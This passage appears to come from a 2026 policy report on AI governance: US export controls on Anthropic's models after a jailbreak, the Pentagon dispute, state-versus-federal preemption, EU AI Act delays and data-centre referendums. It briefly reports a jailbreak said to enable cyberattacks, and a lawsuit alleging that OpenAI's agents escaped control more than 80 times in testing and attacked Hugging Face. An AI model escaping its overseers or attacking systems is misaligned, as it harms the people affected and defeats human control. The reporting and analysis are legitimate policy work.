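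At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government could have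 easily checked it and published what it found.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide.

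On 26 June, Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his letter: "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the White House's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

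The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was publicly available again the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July.

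### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the end of July but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on.

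On 30 October, the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index of what it withheld, 60 pages in all:

- the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a draft executive order of 24 May, the only record that the government listed as covering its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

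Even this index shows that officials were approving lists of trusted partners five weeks before they had finished the framework for doing so, and that the only document on legal authority is older than the order that called for the framework.

The government's grounds for refusal include national security, companies' confidential information and the privacy of advice to the president. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a list of organisations that use a model to find their own weak points would help attackers. But a developer deciding whether to take part needs to know what the framework requires, and some of those seven pages could probably be released without helping an enemy. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

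### How a voluntary process can work as a licence

The order's disclaimer of any compulsory licence applies only to its section on frontier models. Another clause in the Federal Register text lets agencies keep every power they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore did not need authority from the order to restrict Fable.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. It has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment.

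Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, linked the bureau's powers to the voluntary framework at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

A company that gets a "voluntary" request has to compare two costs. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, *L* the loss from a shutdown and *q* the chance that refusing leads to one. The company does better to cooperate if

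*c* < *qL*.

If a limited launch costs $200 million and a shutdown would cost $1 billion, cooperating is cheaper whenever *q* is above 20%. After 12 June, any developer would probably have estimated *q* to be higher than that. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

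The threat can work even if the law behind it is weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", partly because Fable's users receive only answers to their questions, never the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the export bureau had issued three opinions since 2009 that did not treat remote use of software as an export. The House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The letter also applied to foreigners everywhere, although the regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

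The government could respond that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts this argument would succeed, because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in America a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work out much of its source code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build hacking tools, but that a ban on all foreign access would need further justification.

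An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Judges may be slower to stop such restrictions than Just Security predicted, because the department could cite a statute and then end the restriction before a court decided whether the statute applied.

### Can the government punish a company for its stance?

Anthropic had already been fighting the administration for months. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and Trump told every federal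 agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
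| First ruling | Blocked the designation in March | Left it in force in April |
| Later ruling | Found it unlawful in August | Upheld it 2–1 in September |

The California judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration and that no credible threat lay behind it.

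The appeals court gave more weight to the military's judgement. In April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, MeriTalk reports. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's lawyer arguing that the Pentagon could choose not to buy the product if it disliked it. In September, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

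The two results can coexist because they concern different laws. A company can therefore convince one court that officials retaliated against it and still carry the same label under another statute. The procedure was also poor. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive the Pentagon's 3 March determination until 19 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the company had already gone to court ten days before that.

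The evidence on the export controls fits either an honest overreaction or an attempt to punish Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls (FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and two weeks later the White House restricted OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon. Outsiders would have a much better chance of telling which explanation is right if the department had published its reasons and its tests of rival models.

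### What discretion is good for

One advantage of discretion is speed. The letter arrived three days after Fable went on sale, whereas public rulemaking takes months. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, waiting for a rule would have been reckless. Secrecy was also useful, because a full public explanation would have taught people the technique.

Officials may also need to deal with a few cases before anyone can write a sensible law. In June, the industry had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks, so a law written in May could hardly have used one. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump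 Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* similarly treats the order's classified benchmark as a foundation for compulsory review later.

*Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a broader version of this argument, in which governments respond to deep uncertainty about AI by quickly building up their ability to govern it. That takes staff and preparation, which critics found lacking in June. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that the administration had hired no experts in advance and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). Congress also learns little from a trial run when it can't see the rules and results.

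Defenders can point out that the bargaining led Anthropic to add a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. But the filter may have added little safety, since, according to Anthropic, government testers judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

### What a published procedure could fix

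Companies complain mainly that discretion gives them no warning and no reasons, that courts act too late, and that officials can do favours. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who control a company's revenue can also extract concessions from it, including limits on speech. Companies may then keep quiet about the system. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

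A published procedure could meet much of this without giving up the benefits.

| Complaint | What the procedure could require | What could stay fast or secret |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Published criteria and a named decision-maker | The questions in the test |
| No reasons | Written reasons for the company at once, and for the public after a fix | The jailbreak technique |
| Late court review | Expiry after 14 days unless a judge extends the order | The first order, which takes effect immediately; classified evidence, which the judge sees in private |
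| Favours | The same test for every comparable model, and a public list of decisions | Trusted partners' names, which a congressional committee could check in confidence |

Under these rules, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable on the evening of 12 June, but it would then have had to try the same prompts on GPT-5.5 and other models already on sale. If Anthropic's account of its tests is right, the department would have had to restrict those models too or explain why Fable was different, and Fable would probably have returned sooner.

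Some of this would not need a new law. Mayer Brown suggests the export bureau could publish a control in an existing category for newly restricted technology, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies might then design models to score just below the thresholds. The bureau could reduce that problem by publishing which abilities it tests while keeping the questions secret and changing them often.

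Favouritism is the hardest problem to fix, because officials could write criteria that suit a friendly company. Just Security argues that firms confident of their access to the White House can gain more from discretion than from comprehensive regulation. Yet by late June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing the administration to codify its review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They may have found access less reliable than they expected, or they may have hoped to help write the rules.

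A published procedure would also do little good if officials could avoid it by using another power. Trump's order set out a vague procedure, and the Commerce Department bypassed it within ten days. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model for safety reasons, as the FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risks. The Pentagon would still be free to choose its suppliers, so Congress would need to limit separately when the Pentagon can label an American company a security risk.

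## Which level of government decides, and who can block it

Even a carefully designed federal regulator would not settle whether California or New York may set stricter rules. Companies and campaigners fight hard over this question because each side expects some governments to treat it better than others.

### Venues and veto points

Political scientists call any body that can decide an issue a venue. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that people who lose in one venue look for another, where officials may see the issue differently. US tobacco policy changed this way. Baumgartner points out in *Policy Competition and Friction* that health agencies took control of more of the decisions, rather than the Department of Agriculture slowly changing its mind about smoking and health. In 1994, Mississippi's attorney general opened another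 venue by suing cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Other states copied the suit, and a settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and ended its billboard advertising, as Baumgartner and Jones recount in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*.

Some venues are much easier to get a decision from than others. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts the actors who must agree before a law can change. In Greece only the parliament must agree, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president all must, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. Policy gets harder to change as the number of these actors grows or as their policy positions move further apart. An actor whose position lies between those of two others makes no difference, because it will accept any change that both of them want.

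The disagreements that can protect a regulator's decision from Congress can also keep an old law in place. Suppose federal AI rules stand at 2 on the same scale from 0 (lax) to 10 (strict). After the midterms, the House might want 8, the Senate 7 and the president 3. The president will sign anything between 2 and 4, because nothing in that range is further from 3 than the current law is. The House therefore cannot get more than about 4, despite the size of its majority, and the Senate's position doesn't matter.

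Suppose state laws already hold developers to 5. The president wants less than that and the House wants more, so Congress passes nothing and the state laws survive. Veto points favour whoever prefers the status quo. In Washington that has usually meant companies that dislike regulation, but once states have acted, those companies need Congress to act.

### From Sacramento to Washington and back

Each side in the American dispute has changed venue after a defeat.

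| Proposal | Who pressed | Veto point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Safety groups for; OpenAI, Meta and investors against | Governor | Veto |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Technology investors and White House officials for; governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups against | Senate | Defeat, 99–1 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Safety groups and Anthropic for; industry groups against | Governor | Signature |
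| Executive order against state laws, December 2025 | White House and investors for; privacy and safety groups against | None before signing; courts afterwards | Lawsuits and threats to funding |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Alex Bores and safety groups for; technology investors against | Governor | Signature, after weakening |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Six House members for; unions and safety groups against | House Democrats | Replacement by a narrower bill |

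SB 1047 passed both chambers of California's legislature easily, but eight of the state's members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won fewer than 50, and the legislature had not overridden a governor since about 1980.

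Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, introduced SB 53. The new bill dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. He influenced SB 53 without drafting it, because Wiener knew what kind of bill he had already refused.

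In New York, the governor can influence a bill more directly. Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act if legislators promised to amend it afterwards. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. But the amended law requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

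Opponents of state laws, meanwhile, had gone to Congress. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into the 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority. The House passed the bill by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

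The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium probably exaggerates the opposition to it. Ted Cruz, its main champion, also voted for removal after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn had collapsed and the moratorium's defeat was clear. Supporters tried again that autumn to pass it through the annual defence bill, but failed.

They had more success with the president. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of fighting the states' AI laws in court. A state whose rules on AI were judged "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, much as it would have under Cruz's version of the moratorium.

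An executive order avoids Congress, but it is much weaker than a statute because it only instructs federal officials. Preemption means that a higher level of government displaces state or local law, and the US Constitution reserves this power for federal law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, therefore argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. The threat evidently did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

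Federal pressure may have worked better in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with one based on notifying people, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once, so local businesses might have got much the same result without federal help.

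In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission could not preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast described the past year's main federal attempts at preemption as an order, a framework and a proposed statement, none of them a statute.

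### Ceilings, floors and the draft federal act

Lori Trahan and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, released the draft Great American AI Act in June. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", in the words of a document from Trahan's office, though the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal versions.

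That same week, Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had started running advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing preemption. Carson complained that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates also objected. In July the sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act instead.

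Carson's distinction affects which state rules survive. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Either a floor or a ceiling would override California's 15-day limit. If a state required reports within 24 hours, its rule would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar new state obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, so that states could keep rules more protective than the federal ones.

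A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law requires faster reports but covers fewer kinds of incident. Congress could have either a judge or the Commerce Department decide whether that law is more protective, and the two might reach different answers.

Congress has also used an arrangement between a floor and a ceiling. Under the Clean Air Act, California may set stricter rules for car emissions with federal permission, and other states may copy California's rules but not invent their own. Car makers therefore face at most two standards. A similar arrangement for AI would address the complaint about 50 sets of rules without leaving everything to Washington. But a later Congress or president could still withdraw the permission, as Congress and President Trump did in 2025 when they cancelled several of California's.

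### One national rule or fifty experiments

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls a "patchwork of state regulations". A patchwork is hardest on small companies, since a lawyer who reads 50 statutes costs the same whatever the company's size. Supporters of national rules also argue that Californians shouldn't decide what the rest of the country can use.

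The best-known argument for letting states make their own laws comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. And because Congress has not acted, without state laws the United States would so far have had no binding law on frontier AI.

These arguments are stronger for some harms than for others. Suppose AI agents are breaking into computers across the country, and a California rule would cost the state's developers $1 billion but prevent $5 billion of damage nationwide. California has about 12% of the US population, so its residents would avoid roughly $0.6 billion of that damage. A legislature that counted only the costs and benefits to its own residents would reject the rule, despite its net benefit of $4 billion to the country. A state with no developers could make the opposite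 mistake and adopt a rule whose costs far exceeded its benefits, because people elsewhere would pay the costs.

Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories also works badly here. Ohio and Texas get the same model as California, so nobody can compare what happens with and without California's safety rules, and an escaped agent would put the rest of the country at risk. States can still compare procedures. Two years of incident reports under California's 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit would be useful to anyone writing a federal law. Overall, the case for a national rule is strong for this kind of harm, provided that Congress writes one, since a moratorium on state laws without a federal standard would not reduce the harm.

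The case for letting states experiment is much better when the harm falls mostly within one state. If an employer in Denver uses software that unfairly rejects older applicants, most of the people affected live in Colorado, as do most of the voters who can respond. Another state can try a different law, and researchers can compare complaints and hiring in the two states. A company that recruits in 20 states may have to follow 20 different rules, but employment law already differs between states, and large employers manage.

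The Great American AI Act's division between development and use roughly matches this result. It fits the patchwork argument less well, since the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which can easily afford lawyers. Small companies have more to fear from conflicting laws on use, which the draft left in place. The administration, however, made Colorado's law a main target, although most of it concerned decisions about people in Colorado.

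The task force may also struggle to persuade judges that a state law is invalid because it affects companies elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

### Attorneys general go to court

Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, who can usually sue a company without asking the legislature or the governor. The suit relies on existing general laws, so opponents have no bill to block and have to win in court.

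On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against activities that endanger the community. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws and missed signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and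 strengthened its safeguards.

Attorneys general of either party can take this route. In June, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed what he called the first state suit against OpenAI, over harm to children and other users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. At least eight states were already suing the company over its chatbots when Bonta filed.

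Investigations can also reveal information that no federal rule requires companies to publish. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, so subpoenas are evidently of limited use until a judge enforces them.

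Public nuisance is an uncertain basis for regulating AI. California cities and counties used it successfully against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state had stretched the doctrine too far. If Bonta wins, one San Francisco judge could write rules for how OpenAI tests models used everywhere. Voters in other states could not remove the judge or Bonta. But OpenAI would hear the evidence and could appeal, which is more process than the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June.

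Federal preemption might not end these suits, because the FRONTIER Act would preserve "generally applicable law", the kind Bonta is using. OpenAI could still argue that a court order about testing amounts to a new obligation on a developer, and it is unclear whether judges would agree.

### Europe reopens the AI Act

The EU has a single law for all 27 countries, but business groups began asking to change it before much of it applied. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. In November the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, arguing partly that the technical standards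 companies needed were late.

The European Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act in June 2026. Its *AI Act* (2026) says the aim was to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. National governments gave their final approval by the end of the month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), about five weeks before the high-risk rules were due to begin.

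| Part of the AI Act | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | No change |
| AI Office's powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | No change |

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the high-risk duties themselves, such as risk management and human oversight, stayed the same. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the package eased obligations for smaller organisations and extended the bans to AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Companies had asked for fewer rules, but reopening the law also allowed others to add new ones.

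Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees with those who think the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. On this view, the EU only gave itself more time. But a 16-month delay would probably matter to someone waiting for protection against a biased hiring system.

Many veto points make a law hard to change only while the people who hold them disagree. Only the Commission could propose delaying the act's high-risk rules, and both Parliament and a large majority of governments had to agree. If any of them had refused, the rules would have started on time. They passed the delay in about seven months, compared with three years for the act itself, because by then all of them wanted it.

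A law may be easiest to reopen between its adoption and the day it starts to apply. Companies have not yet paid to comply, and the people it protects have not yet noticed any benefit they would fight to keep. During that period, Colorado replaced its AI Act and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The EU's first duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, a month after the companies' letter, and they survived. Two laws are not enough to prove a pattern, and the general-purpose rules also had the advantage of mostly binding American companies. If the pattern does hold, the RAISE Act will be harder to reopen after it takes effect in January 2027.

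## Referendums, public comments and citizens' assemblies

Elections, vetoes and lawsuits leave the final decision to an official or a judge. Members of the public can also take part directly by voting in a referendum, sending comments to a regulator or joining a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

| | Who takes part | What they can decide | Must anyone act on the result? |
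|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Local or state voters who turn out | The question on the ballot | Yes, unless the vote is advisory or a court strikes it down |
| Public comment | Anyone, though organisations write most of the long comments | Nothing | A US agency must consider comments on a proposed rule, but need not agree |
| Citizens' assembly | Volunteers chosen by lot | Recommendations | Usually not |
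| Company consultation | People the company or its partners recruit | Suggestions | No |

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments.

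Early reports put the number of successful restrictions above 30. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, for example, counted 33 wins, with six more measures leading. Such totals probably include votes against proposals that would have helped data centres. By Bonatesta's count, voters approved 27 restrictive measures and rejected 13 favourable ones.

| Result | Measures | Legal effect |
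|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | No new data centres in the area |
| Partial bans | 12 | No large ones, or only narrow exceptions |
| Moratoriums | 3 | A six-month pause |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Extra conditions for developers |
| Rejected rezonings, permissions and negotiating terms | 6 | The project lacks something it needed |
| Advisory votes | 9 | None |

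Ohio voters passed 11 of the 17 bans. Voters in Wilmington also refused to rezone four pieces of land that a developer wanted for a $6 billion data centre. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force that vote, equal to 35% of the turnout in the last election for governor. About 3,200 people had therefore voted in that election, and a similar number could now block a project that would serve customers worldwide.

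All the Illinois votes were advisory, but an advisory vote can still influence a council that has to face the same voters later. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) collects the local results, including one in Bloomington, where 77.5% of voters wanted a moratorium on very large data centres. The city council had already passed a six-month pause in May and has since drafted regulations.

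Officials and judges also decide which questions reach the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned for a vote on a data-centre ordinance they thought too weak, and the council repealed the ordinance instead. The mayor said repeal would let the city pass a new ordinance immediately, while waiting for the vote would have left the existing one suspended for five months.

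### How much of the building boom is exposed

After the election, some news outlets ran headlines saying that about 40% of planned American data-centre capacity was now at risk. That figure comes from the elections for governor, not from the local measures. Thomas (2026) and Stock and Thornton (2026) both count the capacity planned in whole states. Each local measure covers one town or county, so the share of capacity affected by the local measures is probably much smaller.

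Most of the exposed data center capacity will probably still be built. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that, of the planned capacity it expects to go ahead, only 16% still needs approval. Texas's next governor has promised to pause permits. Rystad thinks a pause lasting until new rules took effect in September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5% of the 121 gigawatts it expects the country to add between 2027 and 2030.

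Later datacenter projects are easier to stop. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimates that builders have already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027, but have not started on most of what they expect for 2028.

### Were these votes about AI?

Most of the ballot questions were about land, money or electricity. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity, or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. A warehouse with no computers could meet the acreage condition.

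Joliet, Illinois, is an exception because it asked voters about data centres to power AI, and nearly 80% said no. In four Illinois townships that asked about data centres without that emphasis, between 74% and 83% said no. Mentioning AI does not seem to have made much difference, though five places in one state are a weak test.

Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, said in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) that blocking data centres gave people a tangible way to fight back against the technology industry. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society called the result a "protest vote against AI and data centers" in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), but said it was unclear which policies would satisfy these voters. Voters worried about electricity bills might accept a data centre that paid for its own power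 lines, but they had to vote the same way as voters who feared losing control of AI, who would not accept one.

The votes are good evidence that people want a say over data centres, but weak evidence of what they want done about frontier models. They also give voters little control over those models. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 66% to 34% that the city must ask them before creating large tax districts. The vote did not stop a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle that was already under construction there.

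A referendum could deal with frontier AI more directly. MultiState counts 23 states where citizens can pass laws without the legislature or governor. Voters there could presumably use that power to pass safety rules, unless federal law overrode those rules. But they can only accept or reject a measure as written, so they couldn't approve a testing law while extending its deadline or lowering its limit on risk.

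### Who brings evidence to regulators

Public comments allow much more detail than referendums. US agencies invite comments on draft rules and also when they are only collecting information, though in the latter case the law does not require the agency to respond.

The most detailed account of who uses this process for AI is the study by Tran and colleagues, which found that businesses cite less than universities do. The researchers searched the Federal Register, found 208 notices, and kept the 40 that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report. These came from ten agencies and drew 13,698 comments.

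The researchers excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. They also removed near-identical comments from organised campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against about 100 comments they had marked by hand. They estimated how many sources each kind of commenter cited, controlling for comment length.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length |
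|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations relied more on legal and government sources than their member companies did, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to their associations. About 42% of the research articles cited had not yet been peer-reviewed, and this share did not clearly differ between types of commenter.

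Many commenters cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 made over half of these self-citations. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. If a few organisations keep supplying regulators with their own research, officials may hear a narrower range of evidence than the number of comments suggests.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the choices open to policymakers instead of arguing for one. Their data don't really support that description, because the study did not examine how commenters used their sources, and a campaign group can cite 50 papers that all favour its position.

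The study also provides little information about ordinary people because it excluded short comments. At least 8,327 of those came from individuals, about 61% of everything the agencies received. A nurse who writes one page about an AI system in her hospital may know something that no university has published, but her comment would not appear in these results.

Comments that cite more evidence do not necessarily have more influence. Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect on regulators, and earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which examined 854 federal rules and found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to protect a rule in court. Agencies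 with a duty to consider comments are therefore more likely to respond to them than to change the rule.

### Comments written by machines

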